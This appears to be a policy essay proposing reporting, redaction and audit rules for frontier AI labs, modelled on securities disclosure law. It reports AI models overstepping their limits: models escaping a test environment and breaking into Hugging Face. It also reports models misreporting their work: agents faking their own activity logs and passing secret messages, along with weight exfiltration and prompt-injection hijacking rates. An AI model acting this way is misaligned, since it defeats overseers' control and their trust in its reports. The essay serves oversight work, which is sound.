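| EU Code, model report | At release, then at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions | Abilities, risks, tests, safeguards, and how the provider has used the model, including to develop other models | The AI Office | Details that national security law protects, and models not placed on the EU market |
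| Connecticut, S.B. 5 | Every three months | Summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk | The lab's own officers and directors | Results that no member of staff has reported |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Evaluations, safeguards, level of risk, and changes since the last report | The public, with fuller versions for the board and staff | Trade secrets, private or legally protected details, and facts that could help someone cause harm |

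The two state laws adopt the quarterly schedule of securities law but not its fixed list of items to report. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* calls for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify which tests the summary should mention or whether its figures should be comparable with last quarter's. A lab could send careful summaries in March and June that differ so much that an official would struggle to tell what had changed. The lab can also propose a slower schedule. Pao and colleagues describe the same flexibility in New York's law.

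The Code's model reports are fuller, and the AI Office can compare one with the next. Connecticut's reports are instead meant to ensure that directors hear the staff's concerns, and outsiders learn nothing from them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest equivalent to a Form 10-K for AI safety. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires each report to describe the threats Anthropic considered, the evaluation results, its safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Each report applies to a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model the public can use, internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report, and any internal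 model doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

The policy's best feature is that Anthropic must review the previous report in each new one. It has to say where its safeguards changed or fell short of its description, which safety goals it missed, and whether its decisions to use risky models internally between reports still look reasonable. A lab under this rule can't quietly drop a promise, just as a company can't leave out last year's sales figure.

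Redactions are a bigger weakness. Anthropic promises to mark each one and usually to give a brief reason, and at least 200 of its employees must see the report without them. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, ran to more than 100 pages and listed one appendix only as redacted. Readers can't judge from that label how much the missing pages matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review by the evaluation group METR, gives some idea of how much redactions can remove. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers.

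If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research. In November 2026 Anthropic said that the company had met this threshold but that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably had not, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's next report will need the review.

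The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small and some made it stricter, but the July revision dropped the promise to show the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Investors would not accept Form 10-K if each company could change its own required items this often.

### Reporting on models inside the lab

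Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed list of items for a recurring report on internally deployed models. They mark four items as priorities because these provide a lot of information with little burden on the lab. Each of their categories contains one of the four.

| Category | Priority item | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, for example in cyberattacks | How the models are related to public ones; scores on a few research benchmarks; the share of internal computing that they use |
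| Usage | The proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | The kinds of task; whether models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering |
| Safeguards | What protections are in place | How the lab has attacked its own safeguards; scores for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and what it plans to do about them | Prohibited uses; staff rules; how the lab reviews its practices; who has access |

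Labs would publish a broad summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or outside evaluators. They already have to prepare quarterly summaries for California, so producing a public version would mostly mean removing secrets from an existing document. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the effort to come at the start, when a lab has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them.

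The list is a good base for a fixed form, and much more specific than the state laws. But a lab could answer all four priority questions without revealing any bad results. It could describe its safeguards and name the behaviours it watches for, but leave out how often the safeguards failed and whether it had seen any of the behaviours. Charnock and colleagues mention elsewhere that recent incidents would be informative, such as a model trying to copy itself out of the lab. The number of such incidents and the results of the lab's attacks on its own safeguards should also be priority items, and a lab with nothing to report would have to write "none".

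A lab that has to publish its findings may examine itself less closely. This risk is smaller for items such as the proportion of changes that a human reviewed, which the lab can calculate from its own records without running a test.

### How often labs should report

AI models change much faster than most businesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The table compares this with the slower trend that METR (2026) measured for 2019 to 2025, when task length doubled every 196 days.

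| Time between reports | Growth at the current pace | Growth at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |

By the time the next one is due, a quarterly report today is about as out of date as a half-yearly report was on the earlier trend. An annual report is nearly useless as a guide to what models can do, but it would still suit matters that change more slowly, such as how the lab governs itself.

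The delay before publication makes the information even more out of date. If a lab reports every six months on information that is 30 days old, readers are relying on information seven months old by the time the next report appears. Task length has grown 3.8-fold over those seven months. With quarterly reports, the growth is 2.2-fold if the delay is still 30 days and just under twofold if it is two weeks.

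One reasonable rule would be that readers should never be more than one doubling behind, so the interval between reports plus the publication delay should not exceed the doubling time. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a quarterly report would have to appear within about two and a half weeks of the quarter's end. Companies have up to 45 days to file a Form 10-Q, so an AI report would need to be much shorter to be ready in time.

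Task length is only a rough guide to danger, because METR measures it mostly on software tasks and a model that can work twice as long is not twice as likely to help someone build a weapon. But most of the dangers that worry labs, such as automated research or sustained cyberattacks, depend on how long a model can work unaided, and no other measure has such a clear trend.

The best argument against quarterly reports comes from Anthropic's experience. Its first policy required a full set of evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set three days late because its teams were still improving their methods, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's record of changes, the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Critics similarly complain that quarterly earnings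 reports distort managers' decisions, but the argument is more convincing for AI because a hurried safety test can miss the ability it is meant to detect.

Labs can report more often than they test in depth, so the Investment Company Institute's compromise would work well. Every quarter, a lab would file a short report on a fixed list of items, most of which it can count or copy from its records, along with any evaluations it had finished and any trends it had noticed. Every six months, it would add a full risk assessment. In the quarterly report, the lab could also disclose that a long evaluation was still running, so that outsiders would know to expect a result.

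A regulator should review the reporting schedule at least once a year, because no interval will stay right for long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same rule would require a report about every six weeks. Labs could perhaps manage that with automated records, but a regulator would struggle to read all the reports. At some point, giving officials direct access to the lab's figures would make more sense than shortening the interval further.

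### New models or fixed dates

Labs publish system cards when they release a model, rather than on a fixed schedule. The cards reach readers when the information is most useful, and they describe the model that people are about to use. But a lab that kept its best model for its own research would publish nothing about it.

Mythos shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April 2026, 42 days after its staff began using an early version. A rule tied to public release would not have required anything until June, when a model of the same class came out. A quarterly report covering the period to 31 March would have been due by the middle or end of April, depending on the publication delay. A report on first internal use could have reached a regulator in February.

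Another weakness of calendar dates is that companies can prepare for them. In several quarters before its collapse in 2008, the bank Lehman Brothers moved up to about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before the quarter ended and took it back a few days later. A lab could likewise pause a risky use of a model just before the coverage date. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting computing use as an average over the month before publication, which leaves out the other two months of the quarter. An average over the whole quarter, with the highest week shown separately, would be harder to manipulate.

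They would combine the two kinds of trigger, so that a lab reports after any significant change in how it uses models internally or after 90 days, whichever comes first. They admit that "significant change" needs a better definition. They discuss one from Delaney and colleagues, which covers any change that undermines the safety case (the lab's written argument that the model is safe enough to use). The length of the report would depend on how much had changed. If nothing had, the lab could mostly reaffirm its last report.

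This is better than either trigger alone, and Anthropic's policy has a similar rule: the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. But the 30 days don't start until Anthropic makes that determination, so a lab that took two months to decide could report three months after its staff started using the model. The 30 days should instead start with the first internal deployment of any model that beats its predecessor on a fixed list of tests. This trigger is cruder and would produce some unnecessary reports, but the lab would have less room to argue about whether it had been met.

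### Items that outlast benchmarks

A fixed item is useful only while the answers remain informative. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but both may soon be too easy for the strongest models. METR has had the same problem. Most tasks in its original collection took people eight hours or less, so it introduced a larger set in January 2026, but a month later METR (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. A benchmark named in a form could be out of date before the second annual report.

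The securities forms have lasted because they specify the subjects companies must report on and leave the measurements to accounting standards, which change over time. Item 303, for example, applies to both railways and software companies. An AI form should similarly require a lab to report how well its models can do AI research without help, while a regulator keeps a separate list of accepted tests. The lab shouldn't choose the tests, because it would be tempted to drop one as soon as the scores became alarming.

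Replacing a test breaks the comparison with earlier reports unless someone runs the same model on both tests. Suppose that Model A scores 70 and Model B 95 on the old test, and that Model C scores 40 on its harder replacement. Nobody can tell from these figures whether C is better than B, or by how much. If B is also run on the new test and scores 15, readers can compare the two directly. METR did something like this in January. It re-tested newer models on the new tasks but none from before 2023, so it could not compare the two trends directly over the whole period. When it used the old scores for the earlier models, the doubling time came out the same, at 196 days.

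A lab should therefore have to run its previous best model on every new test and report the old and new scores side by side at least once. This is like recalculating last year's accounts under a new method. It requires some computing power and keeping the older model in working order, but it prevents the lab from using a change of test to hide a jump in ability.

Other items will mean much the same in two years as they do now, such as the share of training changes that a human expert reviews, the time that models run without supervision, and the number of incidents. If labs hand more of their research to models, these figures may also be more informative than test scores, because they show how much a lab relies on a model that it can no longer measure well.

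## Event reports, permitted delay and redaction

A quarterly report can reach a regulator three months after the most important test result in it. Securities law requires companies to file event reports on urgent news within days of the event. The state AI laws also require event reports, but they do not necessarily require one when a lab discovers that its model could help build a biological weapon.

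### Form 8-K and its clock

Companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These events include signing a major contract, going bankrupt, replacing an auditor and losing a chief executive. The SEC set the four-day limit in 2004, two years after Congress called for faster disclosure in response to the collapse of Enron. Until then, companies had up to 15 calendar days to report some events.

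Most of these events are easy to date. If a finance director resigns on a Tuesday, the report is due the following Monday, and nobody has to decide how important the resignation is. Other items depend on a judgment. A company that has to write down the value of a factory has four business days after it concludes that the loss is material, so it can delay the report by taking longer to reach that conclusion. An AI rule would have the same problem, because a lab's staff can argue for weeks about whether an alarming score is real.

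### The cyber incident item

The closest precedent for AI is Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents and took effect on 18 December 2023. Kimpel explains in *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* that a company must describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days of determining that it is material. The company may leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper its repairs, and it must add missing facts in an amendment once it has them.

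The four days run from the company's decision, not from the break-in or its discovery. To prevent stalling, the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". When it adopted the rule, it gave an example of such delay, in which a board committee deliberately postpones its meeting beyond the time its members normally need to convene.

The US Attorney General can postpone publication by telling the SEC in writing that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30. In extraordinary national security cases, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, after which only the SEC can grant more time. Asking for a delay does not extend the deadline, so a company that gets no answer must still file on time.

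AT&T used this procedure in 2024. It learned on 19 April that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T filed its report on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. An AI rule should likewise leave it to an official to judge the danger of publishing, and require a new decision for each extension.

### What companies filed

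Companies initially reported too much. Debevoise's *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024) counted 11 filers by late March 2024 and found that they were disclosing incidents before they could analyse the financial impact. Many early reports stated that the incident had not had a material impact, even though they were filed under an item reserved for material incidents.

On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked companies to use a different item, 8.01, to report incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet decided. Item 8.01 is voluntary and covers any event a company thinks is important to investors. SEC staff also sent 14 letters questioning individual reports. The counts in the table come from Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), and a company that used both items appears in both columns.

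| Period | Companies using Item 1.05 (mandatory) | Companies using Item 8.01 (voluntary) | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 22 May to 31 December 2024 | 9 | 28 | 5.0 |

The correction seems to have moved reports from one item to the other without making companies disclose less often. By 21 May 2026, Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies under the mandatory Item 1.05 and 50 under the voluntary item, with five in both groups, according to compliancehub.wiki, a compliance website. If the counts are comparable, the mandatory list grew by only three companies in almost 17 months, while the voluntary list grew by 16. Companies may have learned to reserve Item 1.05 for serious incidents, and they may also have learned that they can avoid it by not concluding that an incident is material.

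Among the 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by the end of 2024, the median report came 4.5 business days after the company detected the incident, hardly later than if the deadline had started running then. But this median excludes any company that spends three months deciding whether an incident is material and then concludes that it isn't.

Early reports also left a lot out. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. By Debevoise's count, only seven of the 26 identified a material impact in their first report, and half later filed amendments. Sparse first reports are probably acceptable if readers treat them as warnings and rely on the amendments for an account of what happened.

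A fast report can also be wrong in ways the company already knows about. On 25 January 2021, before the cyber item existed, the bank Flagstar announced a cyberattack and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify who had to decide whether an incident was material, or how. In a lab with the same gap, testers could find a result alarming without any executive having to make a decision about it.

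### Calls for repeal

In May 2025, SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and four banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 (freewritings.law, *SIFMA and other industry groups petition SEC for rescission of cybersecurity disclosure*, 2025). They argued that publicity can disrupt investigations and that the delay the Attorney General can grant is too narrow and complicated to help much. They also complained that criminals use the rule against their victims. In November 2023, a ransomware gang reported one of its targets, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the item had not yet taken effect.

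The associations repeated their request in April 2026 and proposed a narrower rule and a safe harbour as their second choice, according to freewritings.law. In January, the SEC's chairman had ordered a comprehensive review of company disclosure rules, complaining that companies must publish too much immaterial information (Debevoise (2026)). Item 1.05 may not last, though it was still in force when Debevoise updated its tracker in May.

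A confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the problems that critics rightly see in telling the public within four days. The state AI laws already take this approach.

### Publish, or delay and explain

Listed companies in the European Union follow a general disclosure duty instead of a list of events. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. The company may delay without the regulator's approval if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay is unlikely to mislead the public, and it can keep the information confidential. When it publishes, it must tell the national regulator about the delay and explain in writing how it met the conditions, although some countries require the explanation only on request. If the information leaks, the company must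 publish at once.

On 5 June 2026 the EU replaced the condition about misleading the public. A company must now make sure that the information it withholds does not contradict its latest public statement on the same matter. This is easier to apply because a regulator can compare the two. Under such a rule, a lab that had just called a safeguard robust could not delay disclosing that testers had broken it. The rule would still allow the delay if the lab had never mentioned the safeguard, so the condition is useful only if labs must also describe their safeguards.

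The EU also changed how the duty applies to long processes. In May 2005, DaimlerChrysler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, told the chairman of its supervisory board that he was thinking of leaving. The company announced his departure on 28 July, after the board had agreed to it, and its share price rose sharply. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that an intermediate step towards such a decision can be inside information in its own right, so companies had to publish early steps or justify a delay in publishing them. Since June 2026 they have had to publish only the final event. They must still keep the earlier steps confidential, and insiders may not trade on them.

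The change makes sense for investors, since many plans are dropped before they are final. Evaluations also have intermediate steps, such as a first score, a second run and a review by managers. If labs had to disclose a result only after the last step, they could keep an alarming one under review for as long as they liked without reporting it. They should therefore report the first credible result to a regulator, even if they tell the public only after confirming it.

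Article 17 also involves the regulator too late for a dangerous model. Having to justify a delay afterwards gives companies a reason not to delay without cause, but the regulator reads the explanation only after the delay is over. A lab should have to explain its reasons to the regulator at the start of the delay.

### Redaction

Companies can also withhold part of a document permanently. A listed company must file its important contracts with the SEC as exhibits, and these often contain prices and technical terms that competitors would like to see. Until 2019 the company needed the SEC's permission to leave anything out. It can now redact a passage without asking if the information is immaterial and of a kind it treats as private. It must put a notice on the first page and mark each redaction with brackets, and SEC staff can demand the full text and a justification.

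The materiality condition is the main limit on what a company can redact. A company can hide the price it pays for a component, but not a term that lets its main supplier end the contract next month. California's SB 53 has no such condition. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could therefore remove the most important finding in a document if it had one of these reasons.

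A lab should sometimes keep a dangerous finding secret, but it can usually publish the conclusion and withhold the method, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos's abilities without the details of unpatched flaws. Suppose that a model gave working instructions for making a toxin in 14 of 20 attempts. Publishing that result without the prompts would tell governments and hospitals a lot while giving an attacker little help. An AI rule could let labs redact prompts, methods and training secrets, but not the conclusion, the kind of danger or the number of attempts.

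### How fast labs must report incidents

The deadlines for reporting AI incidents differ mainly in what starts the reporting period. New York's rule is in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the similar rule in Illinois's SB 315.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | The company decides that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | The public |
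| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | A state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
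| EU Code | The provider learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California and New York shorten the limit to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU Code's deadline depends on the kind of harm. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying its own weights out of the lab), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

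New York and Illinois improve on the SEC's reporting deadline because their 72 hours start once a developer has the facts, so it cannot gain time by declining to reach a conclusion. California's word "discovering" is more open to dispute, and its 15 days is a long time if a model is still running.

A short reporting deadline is of little use if few events trigger it. It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover an incident during testing, because they are written around models placed on the market, as compliancehub.wiki (2026) points out. The American laws cover unreleased models but define an incident very narrowly.

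### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Under this definition, three kinds of incident require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer's loss of control over a model qualify only if they cause death or injury, and a catastrophic risk qualifies only if it materialises and does harm.

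A model can also cause a reportable incident without hurting anyone, but only if it uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The table applies the definition to invented findings, assuming that nobody has been harmed.

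| What the lab finds | Must it file an incident report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model can give expert help with a biological weapon | No | The model has an ability but has not harmed or deceived anyone |
| Testers break the safeguards on a public model | No | The testers defeated the safeguards, and the model deceived nobody |
| A model hides sabotage in a test that tempts it to do so | No | The lab designed the evaluation to elicit this behaviour |
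| A model falsifies its activity log during an ordinary coding test | Perhaps | The exemption does not apply, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model falsifies its log while writing the lab's own code | Perhaps | Same as above |

An alarming evaluation result therefore does not normally trigger a report on its own. Even the 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident. The state might not learn of the biological result until the lab's next quarterly summary, and the public might not learn of it until the model's release.

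In a finding at the start of SB 53, California's legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models". Oddly, the bill's definition of an incident, a few paragraphs later, does not include the emergence of a capability.

The exemption for evaluations has a reasonable purpose. Testers constantly tempt models to deceive them, and if a lab had to report every time a model did, the state would receive many reports about tests that worked as intended. But those tests are also where a lab is most likely to find out that its model has become better at deception.

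### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was a hard case for this definition. During an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. In July, Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the incident and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. The models might have been deceptive, or might simply have used every means available. The evaluation exemption probably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

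On 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The article says SB 53 covers only incidents outside an evaluation. This slightly overstates the exemption, which applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

Evidence published later that month weakens the officials' answer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The models therefore look much more deceptive than they did in July. Lawyers could still dispute whether catastrophic risk increased, but very little short of a catastrophe would demonstrate an increase if hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real company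 does not.

The incident also shows how much a reporting deadline depends on what counts as discovery. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Depending on the definition, a 15-day limit could have expired before the attack or after OpenAI's announcement.

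The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical controls, if either provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). That definition would probably have covered the break-in, but the final version of the act uses California's.

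Pressure to widen the definition is growing. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop, by 16 November, recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### A trigger for evaluation results

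Arnold and Llerena propose that labs report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest unexpected information, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. That is the right aim, but "unexpected" would be hard to enforce, because a lab could always claim afterwards that it had expected a result unless it had to write down its prediction before the test.

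A workable rule might read as follows:

1. **Qualifying results.** A result qualifies if a model reaches a capability threshold that the regulator has set or approved, or if testers defeat a safeguard that the lab relies on to keep such a model in use. It also qualifies if a model escapes its test environment, enters an outside system without permission or hides its actions from its overseers. In a test designed to provoke one of these behaviours, the result qualifies only if it is worse than the lab predicted in writing.
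2. **First notice.** The lab notifies the regulator in confidence within 72 hours of the first qualifying result. The clock starts when the result appears in the lab's records and a reasonable review would have noticed it.
3. **Confirmation.** The lab has 14 days to re-test, under a plan it fixes before it starts. Someone independent of the team that built the model then decides whether the result stands. If nobody decides in time, it stands.
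4. **Publication.** The lab publishes the main finding within four business days of confirmation. The regulator may allow delays of up to 30 days at a time if publication would help someone cause harm or would obstruct a repair, and if the result does not contradict what the lab is telling the public.
5. **End of delay.** The delay ends when the lab has repaired the problem, the main finding leaks, the lab releases the model or the permission expires, whichever comes first. The lab then publishes the finding with the date of the first result.

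The second step deliberately departs from Item 1.05. If the reporting period started when executives decided that a result was serious, a lab could gain time by keeping the result from them. It could also gain time by not reading its own logs, so the rule also covers results that a reasonable review would have found. Labs will complain that hindsight makes missed results look obvious, and they will sometimes be right. The regulator should penalize a lab for missing a result only when there were signs that a competent reviewer would plainly have followed up.

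Re-testing is necessary because many first alarms will be false. Suppose a lab runs 100 tests, each for a dangerous ability, and the model has the ability in 10 of them. A test detects the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when it is absent. On average the lab gets 13.5 alarms, of which 4.5 are false. An independent second test of each alarm would cut the false ones to about 0.2, but it would also miss 0.9 of the nine true ones. The regulator should therefore keep the first notice on file even if the second test finds nothing.

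The lab has to set its testing plan in advance because it could otherwise repeat the test until the model passed. A dangerous model that fails this test nine times in ten has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts. The plan should state how many runs the lab will do and how it will combine the results, and the lab should report every run.

Fourteen days is a compromise. By METR's estimate of the current pace of progress, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 9 per cent in two weeks, so the result will still be reasonably current. Some evaluations take longer, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work. The regulator could allow more time for these, provided the lab treats the result as confirmed in the meantime and restricts the model accordingly.

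The first notice can be short, giving only the model, the test, the score and whether anyone is using the model. California's incident form covers little more than a date, a reason and a plain description, which is enough for a first notice but not for making a decision. At the end of the 14 days, the lab should send a fuller account that answers the kind of questions Arnold and Llerena raise about the Hugging Face attack: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had, how long the lab took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before.

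Companies' filings under Item 1.05 suggest that labs will report too much in the first few months. This would do less damage than it did under the SEC's rule, because the first notices are confidential and cannot confuse investors. The regulator could correct this as the SEC's staff did, by publishing guidance and asking for fewer trivial reports. It should not create a voluntary alternative with no deadline, since companies quickly switched to one when the SEC suggested it. A lab that reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong should face no penalty.

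Like the rule on deployment, the trigger would need a set of mandatory tests, and Arnold and Llerena also call for minimum requirements for risk assessments. But the trigger would also cover behaviour that nobody was testing for. If the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May included a model getting past its restrictions, the company would have had 72 hours to notify a regulator and 14 days to have someone decide what the activity meant. Both deadlines would have passed before the break-in at Hugging Face.

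## Auditing, certification and enforcement

A lab can meet every deadline in a reporting rule and still send the regulator a false report. Company filings carry the same risk, but investors usually rely on them because many people would face consequences if a filing turned out to be false. Executives sign the filings, outside accountants check the figures, and the SEC and shareholders can sue. Staff who expose a fraud can receive a share of the penalty. Parts of this system date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

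### Executives' signatures

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or half-truth and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also state that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring reportable information to the people who decide what to publish. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report they know to be false faces up to 20 years in prison.

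Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. In 2005 a jury acquitted him of charges over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, although five of his former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty.

The requirement to have working controls is easier to enforce, because the SEC does not have to show that anyone lied. In May 2019 a journalist told First American Financial, an insurer of property titles, that its software was exposing more than 800 million document images. The company issued a statement that evening. The executives responsible for the statement did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw in January and failed to fix it on time. In 2021 First American paid almost $490,000 to settle SEC charges over its disclosure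 controls.

A lab could have the same gap between its testers and its executives, and SB 53 does not require any executive to certify the lab's reports. The Cruise ruling created an incentive for executives to stay ignorant. Requiring certification would partly remove that incentive, because an executive would have to vouch for the system that is supposed to keep them informed.

Anthropic's chief executive will have to sign such a certificate with the company's first annual report. The certificate will cover the accounts and what the report says about AI risk, but not system cards, which Anthropic publishes separately.

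METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. An executive who certified the controls at such a company would partly be vouching for those monitoring systems.

### Outside auditors

Listed companies must also have an independent accounting firm audit their accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for these firms and inspect their work. In 2024 its inspectors found that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

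Inspection seems to make auditors tougher. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those from countries that kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls and doubts about whether companies would survive.

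A financial audit does not cover AI evaluations. An auditor reads the rest of an annual report mainly to see whether it conflicts with the financial statements, so Anthropic's auditor will not check whether a model can help build a weapon.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits cover safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). How much they achieve will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and what they compare it with.

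Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. They describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, requires more access to private information and an examination of the whole company, including internal deployment. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the lab. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

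The levels are useful because a lab could otherwise advertise a short review as an "independent audit". They also show that even a good audit today depends partly on the lab's honesty, which is a serious limitation if the purpose is to catch a lab hiding alarming results.

### Why evaluations are harder to audit than accounts

An accountant can check a company's cash balance with its bank. The balance does not depend on how hard the accountant looks, and accounting standards specify how to report it. Testers evaluating an AI model have no outside record to check their results against, and no agreed standards specify which tasks, tools or scoring method to use. Two competent testers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

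Results also depend heavily on the tester's effort. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described an experiment on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. A lab that reported only the first figure would have described its test accurately but left readers badly underestimating the risk.

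Checking a lab's records is not enough, because an auditor could confirm every score and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody had tried hard to find. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the lab's. That would help, but the result would then depend partly on the auditor's skill, and a lab would have reason to prefer a less skilled auditor.

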